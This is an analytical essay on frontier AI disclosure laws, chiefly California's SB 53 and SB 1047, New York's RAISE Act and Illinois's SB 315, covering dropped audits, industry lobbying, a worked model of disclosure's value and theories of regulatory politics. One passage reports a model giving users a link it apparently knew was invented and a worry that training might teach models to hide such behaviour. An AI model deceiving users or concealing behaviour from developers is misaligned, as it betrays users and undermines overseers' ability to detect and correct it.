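Bommasani and colleagues published the report in June 2025. They took no position on any bill, but their reasoning favored disclosure. Developers know far more about the capabilities and risks of their models than anyone else. The report compares this with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. Legislators cannot tell which limits are justified without learning what developers know, so the first step is to make companies publish it.

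Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and the report proposed ways to collect it without relying on the word of companies, which may mislead the state. It recommended outside evaluators, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. Officials could then use the results to adjust the rules, including the thresholds for who must comply.

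The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as adopting key elements of the report. The law requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents, lets members of the public report incidents too, and gives whistleblowers some protection. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. But the report had advised against using company size to decide who is covered, and SB 53 does that through its revenue test. It also doesn't require an audit, so the state gets the companies' statements with much less verification.

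### What had companies already promised?

Much of SB 53 was familiar to the companies it covers. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 companies eventually signed, developers promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

That last promise is close to SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed it a few months before they opposed the bill. The main difference is that under the Seoul commitments a company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it, while under SB 1047 a court could have overruled the company and made it pay. Wiener had presented SB 1047 as a "commonsense measure" to write companies' existing commitments into law, according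 to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Both bills therefore borrowed from what companies had promised, so following industry practice does not fully explain why SB 53 succeeded and SB 1047 failed. SB 53 also let companies decide what their promises meant, which SB 1047 would not have done.

In July 2025 Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for state, federal or international legislators. It would have required only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS compared nine frameworks and rated Anthropic's and the Seoul commitments the lightest. It was also surprised that Anthropic's proposal had no rule on securing models against theft. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around disclosure, also in July. His bill resembles Anthropic's proposal, but both appeared a few weeks after the California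 report, so the resemblance does not show that he copied the company.

### How SB 53 gained support

Between July and September 2025 the legislature narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) puts it in the committee's September analysis. The main concessions were:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
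- The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers.
- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of models they use only internally. They now send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- The annual audit disappeared.

At least one change made the bill stricter. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100 in the July draft. But the concessions were large enough for the Assembly to send the bill back to the committee. At the start of the hearing on 11 September, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said members had "substantially amended" the bill since July, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The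 Assembly passed it the next day.

More than fifty organisations registered their support for the bill, including AI safety groups, trade unions, parents' organisations, privacy advocates and the University of California. These groups have different concerns, and several rarely work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on the list. In its letter, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

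Five business groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill outright. Four others, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it unless the legislature made further changes. The California Chamber, TechNet and another trade association jointly complained that SB 53 could impose a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, and they considered quarterly reports on internal models unnecessary and a security risk. They also thought existing law protected whistleblowers well enough. Their objections were mostly about the details of disclosure, and they thanked Wiener for the concessions he had already made. This resembles the "second line of defense" that Fung and colleagues observed in earlier disclosure fights.

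Wiener had already given up liability, the provision that frightened developers most. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that SB 1047 would have let the attorney general hold developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm. When Wiener announced SB 53 on social media, he stressed that it created no liability, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

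### The third-party audit

Audit requirements are useful for judging what companies will accept because an audit doesn't restrict what a company does. If companies objected mainly to limits on their conduct, an audit requirement should have been fairly easy to pass into law.

SB 53 had no audit requirement until July 2025, when Bauer-Kahan's committee added one. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they complied with their own safety protocols. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote despite renewed objections from the industry. Bauer-Kahan defended it by saying that companies would write their own protocols, publish them, "and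 then they will have to follow them".

By early September the bill no longer required the audit, even though it would not have begun for more than four years. The law still requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to report how far those evaluators took part in assessing each new model, but a developer that uses none can comply by saying so.

The loss of the audit also makes it harder to detect when a large developer breaks its own framework, which SB 53 punishes with a fine. An auditor would have checked for breaches every year. The outside testers whom companies hire to make a model misbehave might also notice a breach, but they are contractors, and the same round of amendments removed their whistleblower protection. To learn of breaches, the state now depends mostly on the company's own reports and a fairly small group of its employees.

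In New York, as in California, the governor had a large part in deciding how strict the law would be after the legislature had approved something stronger. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. CSIS reports that the first version required a third-party audit, which met "fierce opposition" and does not appear in the signed text. Like California's law, RAISE now requires developers only to disclose whether they used a third-party auditor. The legislature's version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the signed law lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million. The bill also lost its whistleblower protections and adopted SB 53's revenue test of $500 million, though developers must still report incidents within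 72 hours.

The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act does require outside evaluation, unless a new model resembles one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that even this went beyond the Act. Bengio, who helped write the code, replied that they should not "grade their own homework".

Illinois kept a compulsory annual audit in its frontier AI law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law also places duties on the auditors. It otherwise resembles California's law, requiring safety frameworks, protecting whistleblowers, and giving developers 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours to report imminent threats to life.

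The reason the audit survived in Illinois is uncertain. Illinois acted third, and developers already had to prepare for the other duties under the California and New York laws, so the audit was the main thing its law added. The national mood had also changed. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The Trump administration then briefly considered making developers submit their most capable models for government review before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme. After that, Illinois legislators may have found an annual audit easier to defend than California legislators had in 2025.

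In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither requires developers to have their systems audited. AI safety groups supported SB 813 and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*. The Assembly still passed it by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The trade associations may have expected that companies would find it hard to refuse a voluntary audit once one existed.

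Companies seem to have resisted most strongly when someone else would judge them, whether an auditor or a court deciding which risks were unreasonable. The dispute over audits therefore doesn't match the division between transparency rules and binding limits. California kept the duty to follow published promises, which is partly a binding limit, while industry opposition defeated audit requirements in two states.

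### Do only mild bills become law?

CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six were state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, and bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. All nine require or promise a safety framework, published in some form, and steps to assess and reduce risks. None of the newer state bills contains SB 1047's shutdown rule. CSIS concludes that the heaviest approaches "failed to gain traction", while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

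This describes the outcome fairly, but there is little evidence behind it. Only one of the six state bills had failed, and it had passed both chambers. Of the three that became law, the most recent is the strictest on audits. Michigan's bill also requires an audit, though CSIS thinks legislators might still weaken it.

The nine frameworks are not independent of each other either. CSIS attributes their similarity to "coevolution". Largely the same companies, academics and campaigners helped write all of them. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then worked on the EU code, while Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was also vice-chair of the code's working group on transparency. Two of the nine come directly from industry. Their agreement therefore shows what this group could accept, but is weaker evidence that lawmakers in different places reached the same conclusion separately.

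California's legislature was willing to go further than the EU on frontier models, despite Europe's reputation for strict regulation. SB 1047 included a mandatory shutdown capability and duties for computing providers, neither of which European negotiators ever considered. Experts told CSIS that even Europeans who strongly favoured AI safety rules would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

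### Did the industry get the law it wanted?

Critics of SB 53 say it requires little that the major developers weren't already doing. The law's own findings state that these developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A developer may write its own framework, set its own thresholds and withhold trade secrets. If it breaks its promises, the maximum fine for each violation is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company under the law's main duties.

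Some people who distrust regulation praised the law for the same restraint. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had criticised SB 1047 but credited the drafters of SB 53 with respecting technical reality.

Supporters reply that companies can abandon voluntary practices whenever they become inconvenient. Anthropic argued that without a law, developers with increasingly powerful models might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete. The record of voluntary commitments gives this argument some support. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded companies on how well they kept the Seoul commitments, and only Anthropic received better than a C. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Both organisations had registered support for SB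 53, so they were not neutral, but the legislature also found that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient". Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the law, since it would make rivals bear costs that Anthropic had already accepted.

SB 53 also requires more than published frameworks. Developers must report serious incidents, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously. The business groups fought several of these provisions to the end, which they probably would not have done if the law only repeated what companies already did. The leading developers got a law they could accept, but the wider industry would have preferred a weaker one or none.

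Supporters of binding limits also accepted the transparency law, SB 53. After the veto of SB 1047, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored that bill, called the decision "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener. Another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, later sponsored SB 53. Disclosure was probably the most these groups could get past Newsom, and their support for it does not mean they had stopped wanting binding limits.

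## Why can people who disagree about the danger agree on disclosure?

About two weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a critic and a supporter of the bill published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The critic, Dean Ball, later advised the White House on AI. The supporter, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that spring because he had lost hope that it would handle very powerful AI responsibly. They wrote that they still disagreed about the bill, but both wanted transparency, which they called "lower-downside and more likely to gain widespread support than other potential regulations".

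They proposed four measures, which governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

- A developer would announce when it first saw a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, without explaining how it got there. A federal institute could publish the news without naming the developer.
- It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish a safety case, which explains why it believes a model will not cause a catastrophe. It could black out sensitive parts, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
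- Employees who reported extreme risks or broken laws would have roughly the protection that SB 1047 would have given them.

The two men explained their reasons on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Ball thought some of the risks were overblown, partly because institutions are slow to adopt new technology. He doubted that anyone could write good rules for the next few years and wanted companies largely to govern themselves in the meantime. Kokotajlo wanted the government and the public, rather than the companies, to make decisions about frontier AI. He supported disclosure because it "sets the stage for more competent weighty regulations or interventions later".

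Ball and Kokotajlo both supported disclosure partly because they feared that a company or a few officials would control extremely capable AI that nobody else knew about. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make such systems safe. Ball guessed that developers could fix problems as they appeared, while Kokotajlo thought that a single mistake with a powerful enough system could be irreversible. Ball conceded that neither of them knew the answer. He said the companies were best placed to find out but had too little incentive.

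### The value of waiting for a warning

Option value is the value of keeping a decision open until more is known. A disclosure law has it if the reports could change whether policymakers limit what companies do. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* made this argument in July 2025, noting that views differ on whether AI could be catastrophic and that disclosure could help policymakers "determine if further regulation is warranted". Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, similarly expected reports to help policymakers design better-targeted rules.

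An invented example shows how this can unite people who disagree. Suppose a new technology is either dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous and nobody limits it, it will do harm that costs 1,000. A limit costs 100 and prevents all the harm. A disclosure law costs 1 and produces a warning 80% of the time if the technology is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. The government imposes the limit only after a warning.

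For someone who puts the chance of danger at *p*, an immediate limit is worth 1,000*p* − 100. Disclosure is worth

0.8 × *p* × 900 − 0.1 × (1 − *p*) × 100 − 1 = 730*p* − 11.

The first term is the harm that a correct warning prevents, minus the cost of the limit. The second is the cost of limiting a safe technology after a false alarm, and the last is the cost of disclosure. Doing nothing counts as zero.

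| Chance of danger | Limit now | Disclosure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −95 | −7.4 | do nothing |
| 2% | −80 | +3.6 | disclosure |
| 20% | +100 | +135 | disclosure |
| 40% | +300 | +281 | limit now |

The person at 2% (the doubter) and the person at 40% (the worrier) would vote on opposite sides of a bill to impose the limit, but both prefer disclosure to nothing. Disclosure is the doubter's first choice and the worrier's second. With these numbers, disclosure beats doing nothing for anyone who puts the chance of danger above about 1.5%, and beats an immediate limit for anyone who puts it below about 33%. A legislature could therefore pass a disclosure law almost unanimously even if its members were deeply divided about the danger.

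Someone who puts the chance of danger at 0.5% has no reason to join them in supporting disclosure. This person would expect most warnings to be false alarms, so a warning would raise their estimate only to about 4%, below the 10% needed to justify the limit. Disclosure could only waste money or lead to a limit they think is a mistake.

The doubter and the worrier also want disclosure for different reasons. The doubter may learn something that changes the decision, because a warning would raise their estimate of the danger from 2% to 14%, which is enough to justify the limit. Even if no warning came, the worrier would still put the chance of danger at about 13% and want the limit. Disclosure is useful to the worrier only because it may persuade other people, which is close to Kokotajlo's hope that it would prepare the way for stronger rules.

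### What if nobody acts on the warning?

The example assumes that a limit always follows a warning. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency may not be enough if the government learns that a catastrophe is about to happen. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants any federal law to give experts the legal authority to respond.

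If the limit follows a warning only with probability *q*, disclosure is worth *q*(730*p* − 10) − 1. For the doubter this is 4.6*q* − 1, which is positive only if *q* is above about 0.22. The worrier expects so much harm that disclosure has positive value even if *q* is only 0.004. But if *q* is 0.5, disclosure is worth 140 to the worrier and an immediate limit is worth 300, so the worrier much prefers the limit.

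The worrier may still accept disclosure. Giving it up to hold out for the limit makes sense only if the chance of winning the limit is above 140/300, or about 47%. After the veto of SB 1047, its supporters had reason to think their chances were lower. This calculation leaves out crowding out, the possibility that a disclosure law makes a later limit less likely.

In California, *q* depends mostly on politicians. SB 53 sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The office can pass a report to the governor or the legislature. From 2027 it must also give them an annual summary with the companies' names removed. The law does not let the office stop a developer from using or selling a model. If the legislature acted on half of all warnings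 and the governor signed half of the resulting bills, *q* would be 0.25, barely enough for the doubter.

Disclosure also has to produce good warnings. If it detected danger 40% of the time instead of 80%, its value to the doubter would fall from +3.6 to −3.6. If its warnings were perfect, it would be worth 359 to the worrier, more than an immediate limit. So two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about disclosure if one trusts companies' reports more.

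The warning must also come early enough to act on. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, on the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on weak evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities. A limit set after a warning can still prevent most of the harm from a solvent that causes illness over decades. But if an AI system became dangerous within weeks, there might be no clear warning before a disaster.

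Finally, the doubter and the worrier have to agree on what counts as a warning, and people who disagree about AI often don't. Stix and Maas point out that some researchers treat failures in today's systems as small-scale evidence of future dangers, while others think this extrapolation is unjustified (*Bridging the Gap*, 2021). Kokotajlo mentioned a model that sometimes gave users a web link it seemed to know was invented. A developer might train the model until the behaviour disappeared and consider the problem solved, but Kokotajlo worried that such training could teach a model to hide the behaviour. If a company published both the incident and the fix, the disclosure might reassure the doubter and alarm the worrier.

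### Agreement without shared reasons

People can also support the same measure without agreeing on the danger or the purpose. The legal scholar Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that law usually works this way. Judges agree on a result and a modest explanation for it, and leave out their deeper principles.

*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) illustrates the idea with laws that protect endangered species. Some people support them because they think humans have duties to nature, others because they value stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Another example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and nobody had the evidence to base sentences on deterrence. The commission based the guidelines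 mainly on the average sentences judges had previously given.

This kind of agreement lets people with little time reach a decision, and in Sunstein's account, those who lose a case don't have their whole outlook rejected with it. Ball could sign the transparency proposal without accepting that AI companies need strict regulation, and Kokotajlo without accepting that the companies should govern themselves.

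But the theory doesn't explain why people would settle on disclosure in particular. They can also agree on a binding limit for different reasons, as they did with the endangered species laws. Stix and Maas describe another example, in which natural and social scientists united against missile defence systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that restricted them. Something else, such as low cost or the chance to learn, has to explain why agreement on AI formed around disclosure. Agreement also doesn't make a measure good. Sunstein observed that a rule barring anyone under twenty from working would be bad even if everyone agreed on its meaning.

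Stix and Maas proposed such agreements for AI policy as a way for people worried about present harms to work with people worried about more advanced AI. They also warned that the agreements are brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. The parties may stop discussing their differences too early and miss a policy they would all have preferred. They may also agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible development, that doesn't commit them to anything.

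Ball and Kokotajlo avoided vague principles by naming four specific measures, but they disagreed about what a safety case should contain. Ball thought it should show that a model was consistent with the company's own safety plan. Kokotajlo wanted companies to explain why the disasters that other people feared would not happen, so a developer with a weak safety plan could meet Ball's standard and still fail his. Kokotajlo thought one paragraph would be enough for a model as limited as GPT-4, but he expected the public to demand longer and better answers as models improved.

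If this theory is right, support for transparency should be broadest while the wording is general, and some supporters should drop out once a draft specifies who receives the information and what it is for. Similarly, in the surveys of experts and users, people who all favoured transparency wanted different things from it.

### Who pays, and who organises?

Other theories start with the people who bear the costs. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups with small individual stakes are hard to organise. Each person gains from cleaner air whether or not they campaign for it, so most leave the work to others. A few large companies that would pay for the clean-up have much more reason to act.

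The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples in this table come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford University teaching page.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A few people pay | interest-group politics: telecommunications | entrepreneurial politics: closing loopholes |
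| Many people pay | client politics: river and harbour projects | majoritarian politics: welfare increases |

A limit on frontier models is similar to closing loopholes, because a handful of developers would pay for it and almost everyone might be safer. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because somebody has to rouse a public that isn't organised. An AI disclosure law also fits this pattern, but it costs developers less, so they have less reason to fight it. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs a company $5 million and reduces a bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The campaign is worthwhile only if the bill would cost the company more than $25 million. The company would therefore lobby against a limit that cost it $500 million, but not against a reporting duty that cost it $2 million.

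According to this theory, the size and concentration of the costs matter more than whether a rule requires disclosure or restraint. If so, inexpensive limits would pass easily, and companies would fight expensive disclosure rules. The fights over conflict minerals and the SEC's climate rule fit that prediction. The Superfund votes fit less well, because an expensive tax did slightly better than disclosure.

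George Stigler, the economist who found little benefit for investors in the 1933 Securities Act, thought that companies often want regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and serves its interests, for example by keeping out new competitors. One of his cases was the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks and in states where the railways mostly carried freight over long distances, over which trucks competed poorly.

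The railways wanted a binding limit, so Stigler's theory doesn't imply that industries generally prefer disclosure. An established AI developer that wanted to keep out rivals would do better with an expensive licence than with a disclosure rule. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 fits the theory, but its opposition to SB 1047 a year later fits less well. SB 53 would be a strange way for established companies to keep out newcomers, because it exempts small developers from its main duties.

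Wilson also thought economists had exaggerated how often industries control their regulators. In the late 1970s he sent students to study government agencies and test the idea, according to *The Politics of Regulation*, Contemporary Thinkers' page on his 1980 book. Melnick later called Olson's model "seriously incomplete" in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*. American environmental groups had survived for decades on small donations from people who believed in the cause, and had made companies spend enormous sums on pollution control, partly by threatening to tell voters which politicians had bad environmental records.

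Melnick did find companies among the supporters of environmental laws. For example, ethanol producers joined campaigners to promote cleaner fuels in 1990. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that gain when a town bans alcohol sales on Sundays. Melnick thought the companies were usually the junior partners, and warned that a group can benefit from a law without having caused it. Similarly, Anthropic may have gained from SB 53 because the law imposed costs on its rivals, but AI safety groups had sponsored SB 1047 before Anthropic said anything favourable about it, and would probably have wanted SB 53 without the company's help.

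SB 1047 also doesn't fit a simple version of Olson's theory. The bill would have imposed concentrated costs for a widely shared benefit, yet both chambers passed it by large margins. The companies that opposed it needed only a single veto to stop it, and could get that without defeating the whole coalition.

### What if the companies already publish?

A narrower explanation is that transparency laws meet little resistance because they require what the largest companies already do. Sen. Scott Wiener's office presented this as a strength of SB 53, which it said "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 Transformer article supporting disclosure, called it much lighter than actual regulation. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that advocates weren't "telling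 [the companies] what they have to do".

If this explanation is right, the companies that publish the most should favour the law most. Companies' positions on SB 53 roughly fit this pattern. Anthropic endorsed the bill and had also received the best grade for keeping its voluntary commitments. OpenAI and Meta gave what the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* calls soft support, and warned about a patchwork of state rules.

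However, even if the documents are easy to write, a law takes away a company's freedom to publish them late or not at all. Transformer reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on the model's safety tests, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A legal duty would have made little difference to those companies in most months, but it would have constrained them when they were in a hurry. Companies may also worry about what a better-informed government would do next.

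Low cost also doesn't explain why trade associations opposed SB 53. Very few companies have trained a model above the law's threshold, so most of the associations' members had nothing to publish under it. The associations may have feared that later laws would extend the duties to more companies. Low cost also explains only why companies might tolerate a law, not why other people would want it enough to write it and campaign for it.

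### Symbols and blame

Politicians may want a law mainly because it looks like action. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that regulatory laws often reassure the general public while giving organised groups the practical benefits. Once a law passes, most people stop paying attention, and companies can negotiate quietly over how officials apply it. A law that makes companies publish safety documents could be a good way to show action, since it produces visible results whether or not it makes anyone safer.

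Kent Weaver, another political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than earning credit. One way to escape blame is to leave a difficult choice to somebody else. Roosevelt's wish to avoid seeming to guarantee new securities fits this theory. Disclosure also helps legislators with the evidence dilemma. If AI causes a disaster, they can point out that they made companies report the risks, and if it doesn't, nobody can accuse them of holding back a useful technology.

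Binding limits can be symbolic too, as Newsom's worry about a false sense of security suggests. The symbolic theory is hard to disprove, since a weak law may be an empty gesture or the most that sincere supporters could get. SB 53's confidential reports on internal models are hard to explain with this theory, because the public gets little reassurance from documents it never sees.

Disclosure can even increase the risk of blame, because an official who receives a warning and does nothing is easier to blame than one who never knew. Politicians who wanted only to protect themselves would prefer companies to inform the public directly or to send the warnings to somebody else's office. SB 53 partly fits this pattern, because the legislature gave the incident reports to an emergency agency and will normally see only anonymous summaries.

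If politicians supported a disclosure law mainly as a symbol or to avoid blame, we would expect them to celebrate its passage and then neglect its enforcement. We would also expect them to be reluctant to pay for inspectors, even if the money came from general taxes and cost the companies nothing.

### A right to know

Some people would want disclosure even if it had no measurable effect. In their TIME article, Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that, "as a matter of basic democratic rights", people deserve to know what principles powerful AI systems are trained to follow. They thought it would be inconsistent with republican government for only companies and a few senior officials to know about AI that could change the world. The 1986 law that created the Toxics Release Inventory has the words "Community Right-to-Know" in its title.

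Bad results would weaken this reason less than the others. If a study showed that nobody reads safety frameworks, the case for them as a way to make companies safer would be weaker, but people could still have a right to read them. Someone who supports disclosure for this reason should also care more about public documents than about confidential reports to the state, and dislike broad exemptions for trade secrets. SB 53 lets developers black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

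A right to know can explain why people want disclosure, but not why they would choose it instead of a limit, since people can have both a right to know what a factory releases and a right not to breathe it. The right also doesn't establish how much the public is entitled to know. Ball did not want everything inside OpenAI to become public, because he was concerned about intellectual property and national security.

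### Separating efficacy from low cost

These explanations can all be partly true, and most of them predict that a mild disclosure law will be popular. Telling them apart requires looking at a more demanding law, because each explanation predicts a different response when a legislature adds outside checks on companies' reports, money for staff to read them, and penalties large enough to matter.

| Why people support disclosure | Response to checks, staff and penalties | Another sign to look for |
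|---|---|---|
| They think it works | support holds or rises | they want officials to have the power to act on warnings |
| They agree on the measure but not the reasons | some leave as the purpose becomes clearer | general wording attracts more support than detailed wording |
| It imposes no large cost on an organised group | opposition grows with the cost to each company | cheap limits pass and expensive disclosure fails |
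| Companies already publish | companies' support falls | the companies that publish most support it most |
| Politicians want a symbol or protection from blame | politicians resist paying for enforcement | interest fades after the law passes |
| People have a right to know | support holds if the additions make the information more truthful | they object to secrecy more than to weak results |

The most useful comparison is between people who support disclosure because they think it works and people who accept it because it asks little of them. The first group should want checks, staff and penalties, because false or unread reports produce no useful warnings. The second group's support should fall if the law adds these measures.

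But even someone who sincerely believes in disclosure may reject an expensive check. In the invented example, perfect warnings would be worth an extra 13.4 to the doubter and 78 to the worrier. If an audit system that achieved this cost 30, the worrier would support it and the doubter would oppose it, though both believe that disclosure works. So when adding a check reduces support, the drop is better evidence that people backed disclosure for its low cost if the check is inexpensive compared with the danger they say they fear.

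The doubter and the worrier might also want different checks. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 5% would be worth 4.9 to the doubter and 3 to the worrier. Detecting 90% of dangers instead of 80% would be worth only 1.8 to the doubter but 36 to the worrier. So the worrier should want auditors who search for hidden problems, while the doubter should care more that auditors don't exaggerate small ones.

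Some advocates clearly pass the test. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that complete openness about AI research would make rules much easier to write and enforce. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* treats transparency as part of a safety agreement between the United States and China, and discusses giving outsiders enough real-time access to data centres to be confident about what happens there. Such access would be burdensome for any developer. In both cases, disclosure supports binding limits instead of replacing them.

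Ball and Kokotajlo's plan includes some inexpensive verification in the form of whistleblower protection. Ball considered this essential because the plan involved no government audits or investigations, so employees would have to reveal broken promises. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed them, supported the plan but doubted that companies would always follow it in good faith, and thought the law should also require testing by outsiders. Kokotajlo might have agreed, since he wanted stronger regulation. Ball might not have, because he feared that regulation would draw AI companies and the national security agencies closer together.

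For SB 53, the explanation depends on whose support one considers. The sponsors backed a version with an audit and larger penalties. The legislature later removed the audit and reduced the penalties to satisfy the bill's opponents, and it also exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The sponsors seem to have believed in disclosure and accepted a weaker law to get it passed, while much of the industry behaved as the low-cost explanation predicts.

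The audit is an imperfect test because companies might dislike paying for it or being judged by an outsider. A legislature could separate these two reasons by offering to pay for the audits. If companies then dropped their objections, the expense had been the problem. If they still objected, they were probably more worried about what an auditor might find.

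## Are the frontier AI transparency laws changing what developers do?

An auditor's findings, like anything else a transparency rule produces, make a difference only if somebody acts on them. The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think this rarely happens. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they looked at mortgage papers, medical consent forms, privacy notices and many other documents that companies and professionals must hand out by law. They concluded that most people don't read them, many who try can't follow them, and few who understand them choose differently.

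They doubted that better-written disclosures would help. A short form leaves out what a person needs for a complicated decision, and even a good form competes for attention with all the others the person receives. In their view, legislatures keep ordering disclosure because it costs the government little and appeals both to supporters of free markets and to people who want individuals to decide for themselves.

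Data on reading habits support them. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked about 48,000 visitors to 90 software companies' websites. One or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did left it too soon to have read much.

Hardly any chatbot users will read a safety framework either. The usual reply is that experts can read it and act for them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote mainly about lay people facing an unfamiliar choice. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group that commented on the draft of California's frontier AI report in 2025, expected other readers: regulators, researchers, and businesses that build products on the models.

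Such readers could be enough, even if there are few of them, because the revenue they control matters more than their number. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and could remove a risk by spending $50 million. If two in every thousand customers read its framework and leave, it loses $20 million, so it saves money by keeping the risk. But if a few large business customers who bring in 5% of its revenue threaten to leave, it could lose $500 million. A single fine under SB 53, at most $1 million, would hardly affect the decision.

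### What has the law put on the record?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of that model's risks. Anthropic published its framework under the law in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but probably not for abandoning a voluntary pledge. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises out of the enforceable document.

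The law sets no minimum for what developers must commit to in their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that a developer could write that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it considers them unimportant. The group quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as admitting that it "does a little, not enough."

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, published in January 2026, rated SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale. No principle got the top mark. The analysis rated security, transparency and cooperation "partial"; safety, accountability, governance, reliability and human-centred design "vague"; and data stewardship and explainability "absent". It concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", but that safety requires demonstrated capabilities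 and verified compliance.

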